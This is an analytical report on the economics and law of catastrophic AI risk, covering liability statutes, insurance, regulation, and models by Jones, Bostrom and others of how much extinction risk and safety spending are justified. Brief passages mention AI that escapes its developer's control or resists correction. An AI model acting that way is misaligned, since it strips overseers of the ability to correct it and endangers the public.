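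Oil spills show how a government can claim for losses that no individual would sue over. Damage to a coast may harm millions of people slightly, including many who have never visited it. Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, federal, state and tribal officials act as trustees for the public. They can recover the cost of restoring the coast and compensation for its lost use in the meantime. After the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010, BP agreed to pay up to $8.8 billion for damage to natural resources.

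Trustees often seek replacement habitat instead of estimating what each person lost. Suppose a company's spill destroys 100 hectares of marsh, which recover after ten years. The company creates new marsh nearby, which starts working after five years and then lasts for 50. At a discount rate of 3%, which American officials commonly use, it must create about 38 hectares. At 7%, it must create about 71 hectares. A higher rate usually reduces what a polluter owes, but here it increases the obligation because the public loses the old marsh before it gets the new one.

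A similar trustee could claim damages for a data leak that cost millions of people $10 each, and spend the money on repairing the faulty systems. It could also represent future generations in a dispute over lasting damage. But this works only if the company can pay and the loss can be restored. New marsh can replace much of what the public lost in an oil spill, but no project can replace an extinct species or a million people killed by a virus.

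### State laws and insurance in 2026

American states have begun to define AI catastrophes without making developers pay for them. California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (California Legislature, 2025), covers the foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

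Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that the definition covers only harm from a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft; or escape the control of its developer or user. A model that gradually caused widespread unemployment, for example, would fall outside the definition.

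California's law requires large developers to publish their safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. The current maximum is 0.1% of the damage that the law counts as catastrophic. The state imposes these penalties for failures such as misleading the public or ignoring a published plan, not for the disaster itself.

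New York's RAISE Act is similar. The version signed in December 2025 defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damages, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The governor signed it a week after President Trump issued an executive order intended to override state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a March 2026 amendment brought the act closer to California's law, including some of its main definitions. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

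New York's amended RAISE Act imposes its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act gives victims no new right to sue, so they would have to rely on ordinary injury law.

Two proposals would change that law in opposite directions. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would protect developers from civil claims over disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion of property damage. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that a developer would qualify for this protection if it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute,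 an advocacy group, published a model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), that would impose strict liability for disasters of roughly the same size. It would make all the developers involved jointly liable and allow class actions. A company that published an AI model's files would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes.

The five-year limit matters because criminals could keep using the files to cause harm long after it expired. The Illinois bill would have a worse effect on incentives. A developer might owe compensation for an accident that killed 90 people but nothing for one that killed 100, even though society has more reason to prevent the larger accident.

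Insurers have also been withdrawing cover. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses in January 2026 that exclude injury and damage caused by generative AI from general liability insurance. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. Each insurer decides whether to use such clauses, so some businesses still have AI cover. Ordinary home insurance has long excluded nuclear accidents too, but victims can claim from the Price-Anderson insurance and pool, which have no equivalent for AI.

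### Regulation before a disaster

Shavell concluded that governments can use safety regulation when companies could not pay for the harm they might cause. A regulator can require testing or forbid a release whether the developer has $1 billion or $1 trillion. It can also act before anyone dies, which matters most when the loss is irreversible.

Ramakrishnan argues that liability alone can make AI more dangerous. A developer that investigates a possible fault creates evidence that victims may later use against it, so it has a reason not to look. This is a particular problem for AI because the companies hold much of the knowledge needed to find new dangers.

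Liability can also encourage a company facing bankruptcy to gamble. Suppose a developer has assets of $200 billion and expects to lose a lawsuit for $300 billion. A risky new release has a 30% chance of earning $200 billion and a 70% chance of causing another $500 billion of harm. If it succeeds, the shareholders keep $100 billion after paying the judgment. If it fails, they are left with nothing, just as they would have been without the release. On average, the release gains the shareholders $30 billion but costs society $290 billion.

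Ramakrishnan would therefore require developers to investigate their systems and let independent experts check the results. He also considers extra damages against companies that fail to look for risks, and personal liability for their directors after a catastrophe. Shavell noted that the threat of prison can deter people whom financial penalties cannot, though it is costly to use.

Weil doubts that regulators know enough to write good rules. They can require known precautions, but they are less able to make companies search for new ones. A developer that expects to pay for its mistakes has a reason to keep searching, and it may know far more than the regulator about which measures would work.

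His argument is strongest for serious harms where victims can sue and developers can afford to pay, as in the suits over chatbots and suicide. Lawsuits can also bring out information. Ramakrishnan notes that the family in the Raine case alleges OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. A regulator could use evidence of that kind even if the case led to only a modest award.

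Regulation is better suited than liability to a loss that no company could pay for, especially if the first serious failure could be the catastrophe. But Shavell pointed out that a company which follows every safety rule still does not pay for the risk that remains. If regulators approve a release with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $100 trillion loss, the public bears $10 billion of expected harm. A tax could make the developer pay for that harm in advance. Weil thinks such a tax would be hard to set because it is hard to measure how much each release adds to the risk, but a jury applying his formula would need the same estimate.

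## Charles Jones's models of growth, extinction and safety spending

Before a regulator approves a release that could cause extinction, it needs to know roughly how much risk the benefits could justify. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones built two models in which AI makes everyone richer but may also kill everyone. He used them to calculate the largest chance of extinction that a planner who adds up everyone's wellbeing should accept.

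The planner has to compare lost years of life with extra consumption. Jones started from a value of a statistical life of about $10 million. A 40-year-old American may live another 40 years, so each year is worth about $250,000, roughly six times the $40,000 an average person consumes in a year.

### When to switch the AI off

In the first model, AI raises consumption by 10% for each year that people use it, and each year of use carries the same chance of extinction. The planner chooses only how long to use it. For simplicity, all the growth and risk arrive at once, so society either dies out immediately or enjoys the higher consumption for ever.

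Another year of use is worthwhile as long as the extra consumption outweighs the expected loss of life. If g is the growth rate and p the yearly chance of extinction, the planner should stop when:

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = g ÷ p

With growth of 10% and a yearly risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 10. The left-hand side is 6 today, so the planner should use the AI. As people grow richer, an extra dollar does them less good, so a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption and the left-hand side rises. The planner stops using the AI when it reaches 10. If the risk is 2%, the right-hand side is only 5, and the planner should never start.

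How fast the ratio rises depends on curvature, η. If η is 1 (logarithmic utility), the ratio rises by 1 each time consumption grows 2.7-fold, so consumption must grow 55-fold for the ratio to rise from 6 to 10. If η is 2, consumption has to grow by only 57% for the same increase.

| Curvature (η) | Consumption when use stops (today = 1) | Years of use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
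| 1 | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

Jones describes the yearly risks of 1% and 2% as made up. The answer is sensitive to the risk chosen, since the planner with logarithmic utility would use AI for 40 years at a 1% risk but not at all at 2%.

The ratio of six is also uncertain. Dividing $10 million by 40 assumes that people value a year of life in their seventies as much as next year. If they discount their own later years at 3%, valuing a life at $10 million implies about $433,000 a year, or almost 11 times consumption. The planner should then refuse the AI even at a yearly risk of 1%.

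Rich and poor people would also choose differently. If η is 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 times yearly consumption to someone who consumes half the American average, and 13 times to someone who consumes twice the average. At 10% growth, the poorer person should accept a yearly risk of up to 4%, and the richer person only about 0.8%.

### Why the discount rate cancels

The stopping rule contains no discount rate. In this model, every future year has the same consumption, so an endless future is worth 1 ÷ ρ years of present wellbeing. That is 1,000 years at Stern's ρ and about 67 at Nordhaus's. Extinction destroys all of those years, and growth improves all of them by the same proportion. The number of years therefore multiplies both the loss from extinction and the gain from growth, so it doesn't affect the choice. Population size cancels for the same reason.

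The dispute between Stern and Nordhaus over ρ therefore does not affect the result here, but their dispute over η does. The highest acceptable chance of extinction is 33% with Stern's η of 1 and 4% with Nordhaus's η of 2. A low η favoured protecting the future in the climate debate, but here it supports taking a larger risk of extinction because it gives more weight to richer descendants' gains from AI.

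The discount rate cancels only because everything happens at once and nothing grows without AI. Houlden drops both assumptions in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, where the risk arrives year by year and consumption grows by 2% a year whenever the AI is off. With η just above 1 and a yearly risk of 1%, the best period of use falls from 37 years to 15.

With logarithmic utility, the planner in this version should stop when:

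value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = (g − 2%) ÷ p − 2% ÷ ρ

If g is 10% and p is 1%, the right-hand side is 7.5 when ρ is 4%, 7 when ρ is 2%, and 6 when ρ is 1%. The ratio starts at 6, so the planner should use the AI for 15 years in the first case, 10 years in the second, and not at all in the third. More patient planners are more cautious because extinction would also destroy the wealth that later generations would have had without AI. If η is 2, the planner should refuse the AI at any ρ below 7%. The first model's 4% risk therefore depends on the assumption that AI is the only source of growth.

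### What unlimited wealth is worth

Jones's second model includes ordinary growth from the start. The planner decides once whether to adopt the AI. Adoption carries a single, immediate chance of extinction, and the survivors enjoy faster growth ever after. The planner should adopt the AI if the risk is below:

1 − (value of the future without AI ÷ value of the future with AI if it is safe)

Suppose η is 2, today's consumption is 1, and a year of life is worth six years' consumption. Wellbeing in any year then equals 7 − (1 ÷ consumption). It is 6 today and can never exceed 7, however rich people become. Economists call this bounded utility. Even with infinite consumption, a person would be only a sixth better off than the average American is now.

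Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. Mortality and the planner's other discounting together reduce the weight of future wellbeing by 2% a year, so the future is worth (7 ÷ 0.02) − (1 ÷ 0.04), or 325. The first term is the discounted value of staying at the maximum wellbeing of 7 forever, and the second is the discounted shortfall from that maximum. The second term divides by 0.04 because growth shrinks the shortfall by 2% a year, in addition to the 2% discounting.

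| Future | Total value | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 325 | |
| AI raises growth to 10% | 342 | 4.9% |
| AI makes consumption infinite at once | 350 | 7.1% |
| 10% growth and half the mortality | 458 | 29.0% |
| Infinite consumption and half the mortality | 467 | 30.4% |

With an η of 3, the acceptable extinction risk is 1.9% for 10% growth and 2.6% for infinite consumption. The difference is small because 10% growth soon brings people close to maximum wellbeing. If η is 1 or less, wellbeing has no maximum, and the planner should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds that unappealing and notes that economists usually assume an η above 1.

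A fixed maximum may be too pessimistic about progress. Houlden reports the economist Philip Trammell's objection that an infinitely rich person a thousand years ago could not have bought modern medicines. New products may raise the maximum. If AI raised it from 7 to 8, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption would rise from 7.1% to 18.8%. But ordinary research also creates new products, so the analyst should credit AI only with the increase beyond what that research would have produced.

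### Longer lives or more people

Halving mortality strengthens the case for AI far more than extra wealth does. With η at 2, it raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29%. Jones explains that deaths prevented by medicine and deaths caused by extinction are measured in the same units. An extra year of life adds a whole year of wellbeing, whereas extra consumption only moves people closer to the maximum level of wellbeing.

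He then looked at what happens when the planner gives the future more weight. The planner's total includes everyone born later, so the birth rate offsets part of the discounting. Jones lowered ρ minus the birth rate from 1% to −0.45%. For infinite consumption and an η of 2, the results were:

| | More discounting (1%) | Less discounting (−0.45%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality unchanged | 7.1% | 3.1% |
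| Mortality halved | 30.4% | 91.2% |

In Jones's models, a patient planner accepts less extinction risk than an impatient one if AI only makes people richer, because the patient planner puts more weight on the future that would be lost. Patience has the opposite effect if AI also extends life, and it then justifies accepting a 91% chance of killing everyone.

The 91% figure comes from compound population growth. Without AI, the net discount rate is 0.55% a year, including mortality of 1%. Halving mortality lowers the net rate to 0.05%, which makes a constant future worth 2,000 years of present wellbeing instead of about 182. The model holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow half a percentage point faster forever. If the birth rate falls by as much as the death rate, the net rate stays at 0.55% and the acceptable risk returns to 3.1%.

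Jones considered this concern and argued that faster population growth was not essential. In his example, the same number of people are born each year, and AI doubles their lives from 100 years to 200. Without discounting, the planner should accept a risk of up to 50%. The population eventually stops growing at twice its original size. If births halved as lives doubled, total wellbeing would be the same as before, and the longer lives would justify no risk.

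On a person-affecting view, later births do not matter, but longer lives for people alive today do. If ρ is zero and the model includes no births, the future without AI is worth 667 and the future with infinite consumption and half the mortality is worth 1,400. The acceptable risk is then about 52%, compared with less than 5% if mortality is unchanged. A large gamble is therefore acceptable only if the planner counts just the people alive today or the AI greatly increases the number of people. Nick Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence also starts from the interests of people alive today.

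The acceptable risk also depends on how much a planner values extra people. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (2024), the pseudonymous blogger harsimony assumed that AI would raise population growth from 1% to 2% a year. The acceptable risk was 52% when value rose in proportion to population, and 8% when each extra person added less value than the last.

harsimony also warns against applying such a rule repeatedly. Developers release new systems every few months, while Jones's planner decides only once. A society that took a 29% risk five times would have an 18% chance of surviving.

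### Why a similar model permits far less risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, study an AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people and takes over the main decisions in the economy. If its goals match human wellbeing, growth rises from 1.75% to 30% a year. If they do not, everyone dies at once. With η at 1.5 and ρ at 3%, the planner should accept an extinction risk of at most 0.28%. The limit is about 45% if η is 1 and about 0.001% if η is 2.

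Most of the gap between 0.28% and Jones's figures comes from the value of life. Growiec and Prettner set wellbeing to zero at the minimum consumption needed to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With η at 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years' consumption. If annual consumption is $40,000, that is about $17 million, more than the US Department of Transportation's figure for a whole life. Valuing a year of life at six years' consumption instead, with nothing else changed, raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%. The 0.28% limit is therefore hard to defend as a measure of the risk people would accept for themselves.

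Their results support Jones on patience. If η is 1.5, lowering ρ from 3% to 0.2% cuts the acceptable risk from 0.28% to 0.08%. If η is 1, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 45% to 88%. Wellbeing has a maximum when η is 1.5, and ordinary growth will eventually bring people close to it, so a patient planner has little to gain by taking the risk.

Growiec and Prettner also consider disasters that come later, for example because an AI starts with good goals but resists correction when circumstances change. At a ρ of 3% and an η of 1.5, the planner should accept certain extinction if it is at least 196 years away, because discounting by then gives wellbeing less than 0.3% of its present weight. At a ρ of 0.2%, extinction would have to be more than 3,500 years away. Anyone who thinks it wrong to give up all later generations for two rich centuries has a reason to reject a ρ of 3%.

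They also calculate that, with η at 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year for ever to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. The planner can give up this much because income grows by 30% a year, so the remaining eighth would exceed today's consumption within about eight years.

### How much to spend on safety

Jones's second paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), assumes that developers will build the AI anyway and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. Jones begins with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. Jones accepts that the comparison has limits, since the pandemic was short and few people think the response was ideal.

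His rule for the best level of spending has three factors:

safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests that it is at least 0.01. He puts the risk of extinction at 1% over the next two decades, and the value of remaining life at 180 years' consumption, which is $10 million divided by $56,000:

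0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

The full model's baseline assumes a 1% risk that arrives after ten years. Safety spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part. The curvature of utility is 2, and future generations get no weight. The results for the baseline and some variations follow.

| Case | Best spending, share of output each year | Risk that remains |
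|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Future people count, equal in number to people today | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varying assumptions, including initial risks between zero and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of output a year. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in about a third, usually because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

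These percentages look too high given the value Jones puts on life. Reducing a person's risk of death from 1% to 0.67% is worth about $33,000 if their life is worth $10 million. Paying 15.8% of $56,000 every year for ten years costs about $88,000. The March 2025 draft appears to compare the value of remaining life with a single year of safety spending, although people pay in all ten years.

If the planner counts all ten payments, the first dollar of safety spending in the baseline brings only about 42 cents of benefit, so the best amount to spend is zero. Spending 15.8% a year would be right if the initial risk were 10% instead of 1%. The lower bound of 1.8% would become about 0.18% a year over a decade. The simulations use the same rule, so their average is probably also too high. Jones still concludes in the abstract of his published chapter that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be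 justified in most scenarios.

The best amount of safety spending comes out at zero when Jones assumes that spending a whole year's output would lower the risk by only a quarter of a percentage point. Some measures may achieve the same reduction at far lower cost, so the result does not mean that every safety project is a waste of money, and an analyst can test them one at a time. Jones also treats AI as the only threat, leaving aside the interactions between catastrophes that Martin and Pindyck studied.

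### A cost-benefit case for governments

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, evaluated a set of measures using methods that American agencies already use. They considered nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would each kill at least 5 billion people. Combining Toby Ord's estimates for the three gives a 17% chance of such a catastrophe in the next century. On that estimate, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one over the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

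Their programme would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and, they suggest, lower the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in four steps:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Among 330 million Americans, that prevents about 181,500 deaths on average.
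3. At $7 million each, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting at 7% for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.

About $517 billion of the benefit goes to Americans already alive, so the programme passes a cost-benefit test even if future generations do not count. It also passes at a 7% discount rate, the higher of the two rates in the 2003 American circular, because the danger is close. The case for preventing near-term catastrophes therefore does not depend on a low discount rate.

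The least well-supported estimate is that the programme would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley imagine a large set of worlds consistent with what we know, and judge that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This explains what the estimate means but gives little evidence for it. They think 0.5 points is more realistic. If the true figure were below about 0.06 points, the programme would fail a cost-benefit test at a cost of $400 billion.

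The calculation also shows little about AI on its own. More than nine-tenths of the listed costs are for pandemic measures such as vaccines, protective equipment and wastewater monitoring, while AI safety and governance account for up to $10 billion. At the same value per life and the same discount rate, $10 billion of AI work would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Few people who take the risk seriously would consider that target unreasonable, though nobody can measure a change that small.

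Shulman and Thornley have a political reason for leaving future generations out of the calculation. If governments treated the absence of future people as an overwhelming loss, they could justify cutting pensions and medical care for tiny reductions in extinction risk, and voters would not support them for long. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, people pay roughly what their own safety is worth to them. Shulman and Thornley argue that this would still achieve most of the possible reduction in risk. Refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation are an exception, because they do little for most people alive today. Shulman and Thornley would fund refuges only as far as the public is willing to pay.

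### Whether speed makes the world safer

In the models discussed so far, people accept danger in exchange for the benefits of faster growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster growth can also reduce the danger. Suppose the world faces a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe until it develops technology that makes it safe. If that takes 50 years, the chance of surviving is about 61%. If all technology advances twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts 25 years and the chance of surviving rises to about 78%. If no technology ever makes the world safe, catastrophe is eventually certain at either speed.

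One economic reason to expect a safe stage is that as people grow richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so they become willing to give up more for safety. Risk may then rise at first and fall later, as some forms of pollution have done. For this to happen, the value of extra consumption must fall fast enough as people grow richer (η must be high enough), and the government must act on what people want.

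The argument applies to technology as a whole, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe cases where it fails. For example, it can fail when dangerous technology advances but safety measures don't improve any sooner than they would have otherwise. In a version of their example, the yearly risk starts at 1%, and safety measures improve at a fixed pace. Humanity has a 98% chance of never suffering a catastrophe if technology advances slowly, but a catastrophe is eventually certain if technology advances fast enough to outpace the safety measures.

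Moving faster also doesn't reduce the total risk if the danger comes from each new step rather than from each year spent at a dangerous stage. A hundred releases that each carry a 1% chance of extinction leave a 37% chance of survival, whether developers make one release a year or ten. Jones's one-time risk is of this kind. Delaying one AI system by a year while safety research continues is different from slowing all technology, and can reduce the total risk if the research makes the release safer.

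Houlden modelled a pause of that kind. In the model, the AI raises growth to 30%, and a six-month pause lowers its yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause changed the value of the future by anything from a loss of around 0.4% to a gain of 3.27%. The gains came when η was low and either the discount rate was low or the pause cut risk by the larger amount. A planner with a low η uses the AI for many years, so even a small cut in the yearly risk adds up.

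Houlden then let the planner choose the length of the pause. If the yearly risk falls by 10% for each year of waiting, a five-year pause lowers it from 1% to about 0.6%, and a 13-year pause lowers it to about 0.27%. In many cases, the original results included no pause. A correction in August 2025 explained that the code had found choices that were better than similar ones but not always the best overall. The corrected results include a pause in some of the cases that originally had none. The original claim that a pause needs weak curvature or a low discount rate is therefore unreliable.

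### From one person's risk to everyone's

Jones relies on the value of a statistical life, as do Shulman and Thornley. Economists estimate this value from choices involving a risk of death of about 1 in 10,000, often using the extra wages that dangerous jobs pay. It becomes a worse guide as the risk grows, because nobody can pay more than they have.

Jones's utility function shows how large the error can be. If η is 2 and a year of life is worth six years' consumption, a person should give up a share 6p ÷ (1 + 6p) of their consumption for the rest of their life to remove a chance p of immediate death. This is Weitzman's formula for the value of survival, with λ equal to 6.

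| Chance of death removed | Share of consumption, scaled up in proportion | Share of consumption in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 6% | 5.7% |
| 10% | 60% | 37.5% |
| 20% | 120% | 54.5% |

Simple multiplication is close enough for a 1% risk, so this objection only slightly weakens Shulman and Thornley's programme, but for a 20% risk multiplication gives an impossible answer. It errs in the opposite direction when people accept a risk in return for money. In the same model, no increase in consumption could compensate someone for more than a 1 in 7 chance of death, whereas multiplying the risk by a value per life always gives a finite price.

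Wages may also understate how much most people fear death, because workers who take dangerous jobs are probably less worried about risk than those who refuse them. Those workers also choose the risk and are paid for it, while people facing an extinction risk from AI cannot refuse it. The manner of death may matter too. American and British officials have recommended higher values for preventing deaths from cancer than from accidents, and Shulman and Thornley think the same reasoning applies to nuclear winter and engineered pandemics.

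A harder objection is that Jones's planner doesn't consider whether deaths happen together. Suppose each of 100 villagers has a separate 10% chance of dying, or the whole village has a 10% chance of dying at once. The planner treats the two cases as equal, since each villager faces the same risk and the average number of deaths is ten in both. But in the first case the survivors can raise children and keep the village going, while in the second there may be no survivors. Jones acknowledges that many people see the two cases differently, and that their view could justify lower limits on risk.

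Growiec and Prettner cite an evolutionary explanation for the difference. A family line can survive scattered deaths by having more children, but not a disaster that kills everyone, so natural selection should favour greater fear of shared risks. This may explain the instinct, but it doesn't show that a government should follow it. The stronger reason for a government to give shared risks more weight is that the value of a statistical life covers only single deaths, so it leaves out what people would pay to keep their children, their work and their society from disappearing with them.

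Using one country's value for a year of life for the whole world creates a different problem, because that value depends on consumption. If η is 2, the model values a year of life at six times average American consumption for an average American, but at only 1.25 times average American consumption for someone who consumes half as much. The poorer person's death therefore counts for about a fifth as much in money but five-sixths as much in wellbeing, since the two people enjoy 5 and 6 units of wellbeing a year. A global decision about extinction should therefore measure losses in wellbeing.

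In practice, whoever decides on a release will apply their own attitude to risk. Growiec and Prettner suggest that the heads of AI companies may be unusually willing to gamble, or may feel that competition forces them to. In Jones's second model, a chief executive whose η is just above 1 would accept a 35% chance of extinction for 10% growth, while a public whose η is 2 would accept a 4.9% chance.

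## Nick Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

Jones's planner chooses how much risk to accept. A planner who can also choose the launch date might wait for safer AI, but people would keep dying in the meantime. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculates how long to wait before launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. He counts only people alive today and often finds that the launch should come soon. In 2003, when he counted everyone who might ever live, he argued that even an enormous delay is worthwhile if it makes humanity's survival slightly more likely.

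### Ten million years for one percentage point

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk matters more than settling the surrounding galaxies quickly, even though each second of delay means trillions of possible people never live. The galaxies will last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose a tiny share of the future, while extinction would lose all of it. He concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

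If the future lasts a billion years and every year is equally good, a ten-million-year delay removes 1% of the future's value, which equals the expected loss from a 1% chance of losing everything.

Accepting a ten-million-year delay to reduce risk by one percentage point requires a pure time preference (ρ) of zero. At Stern's rate of 0.1% a year, a delay of about ten years reduces the future's value by 1%, so that is the longest delay the same reduction in risk would justify. At Nordhaus's rate of 1.5%, the longest justified delay is eight months.

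In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström quotes a similar claim from a 2013 paper by Bostrom, that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. That implies at least 10 quadrillion future lives, over a million times the number of people alive now.

### Forty years or 1,400

The 2026 paper is partly a reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on developing superintelligence. Bostrom answers that everyone now alive will die even if no one builds superintelligence. He compares humanity to a patient with heart disease who may die in surgery but will certainly die of the disease without it.

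He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If a launch succeeds, medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, for as long as they live. Their average remaining life is then 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability p of failure, launching now raises life expectancy if:

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any p below about 97%. The table shows how this break-even risk changes with the length and quality of life after a successful launch.

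| Remaining life after launch | Same quality as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

Jones likewise found that longer lives justify far larger risks than extra wealth does.

The break-even risk of 97% also depends on ρ. At 3%, the 40 years count as about 18 and the 1,400 years as only about 33, because most of the extra years are centuries away. The break-even risk then falls to 44%.

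Bostrom has since told a critic that he did not mean the 97% figure as an acceptable risk. The figure comes from comparing launching now with never launching, and a society that can wait for a safer system has a better option than either.

### How long to wait for safer AI

Bostrom next assumes that safety research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth every year. Waiting one year cuts it by 5 percentage points, which is worth 70 years of life per person (5% of 1,400). In that year, 2.5% of people die, but half of them would have died in the launch anyway, so the loss is 17.5 years per person and waiting is clearly better.

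If the risk is already down to 10%, launching is better than waiting, because another year cuts the risk by only 1 point, which gains 14 years, while the deaths lose 31.5 years. The best time to launch is when the risk falls to 18.6%, where the gains and losses from waiting balance.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
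| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch, the first because the safety work is soon done and the second because waiting achieves little while people keep dying. With a 50% starting risk of killing everyone and safety progress of 1% a year, the best choice in this model is to launch immediately.

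Assuming a life after launch longer than 1,400 years would raise the 97% closer to 100%, but it has little effect on when the model favours launching. Some readers objected that the 1,400 figure is arbitrary and that a longer one would make the model favour launching at once in almost every case. But with a million years instead, and risk falling by 10% a year, the level of risk at which to launch rises only from 18.6% to 19.2%. This is because a longer life after launch raises the value of making the launch safer almost as much as it raises the loss from dying before it.

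### When impatience speeds up the launch

Discounting lengthens the best delay if superintelligence extends life without making it better. Waiting then doesn't make the near future worse, and an impatient person gives little weight to the extra centuries of life because they are far off. The effect is largest when safety improves slowly. With a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 1% a year, a discount rate (ρ) of 3% raises the best delay from zero to 29 years.

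If superintelligence also makes life much better, each year of waiting is a year without those improvements. Impatient people mind that loss most because it comes first. The table gives the best delay when the starting risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year.

| Pure time preference (ρ) | Life is only longer | Life is also twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 years | 9.2 years |
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years |
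| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years |

In Bostrom's equations, a higher discount rate ρ lengthens the wait before launch, unless life after launch is enough better than life before it, in which case a higher ρ shortens the wait. How much better it has to be depends on how fast safety improves: about 1.23 times as good if risk falls by 10% a year, and about 3.4 times as good if risk falls by 1% a year. For example, if risk starts at 80% and falls by 1% a year, and life after launch is twice as good, raising ρ from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 22 years to 31.

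A planner who cares little about the distant future may want to launch AI later or sooner, depending on the benefits they expect. A high discount rate gives them a reason to wait if they expect cures and long life, but a reason to hurry if they expect abundance within a few years.

### Extra years and who needs them most

The model so far treats 1,400 years of life as 35 times as good as 40, but most people probably do not. Bostrom points out that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately.

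He therefore values each extra year less as a life gets longer, with a curvature of 0.26 taken from health economics. It applies to years of life and is separate from η, which applies to consumption. Doubling the length of a life then makes it only 1.67 times as valuable, so a person would refuse the coin toss. With ρ at 3%, life twice as good and risk falling by 10% a year, the best delay rises from zero to 1.1 years if the starting risk is 20%, and from 6.7 to 8.4 years if it is 50%.

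This is a mild adjustment. On its own, it lowers the break-even risk for 1,400 years from 97% to about 93%.

An average also hides disagreement between people of different ages. If risk falls by 10% a year and nobody discounts, someone with a 10% chance of dying each year should want a launch as soon as the risk drops below 48%. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that the model assumes after a successful launch, so she can wait for a much lower risk.

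Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. Bostrom thinks it favours launching superintelligence earlier, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. People in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations.

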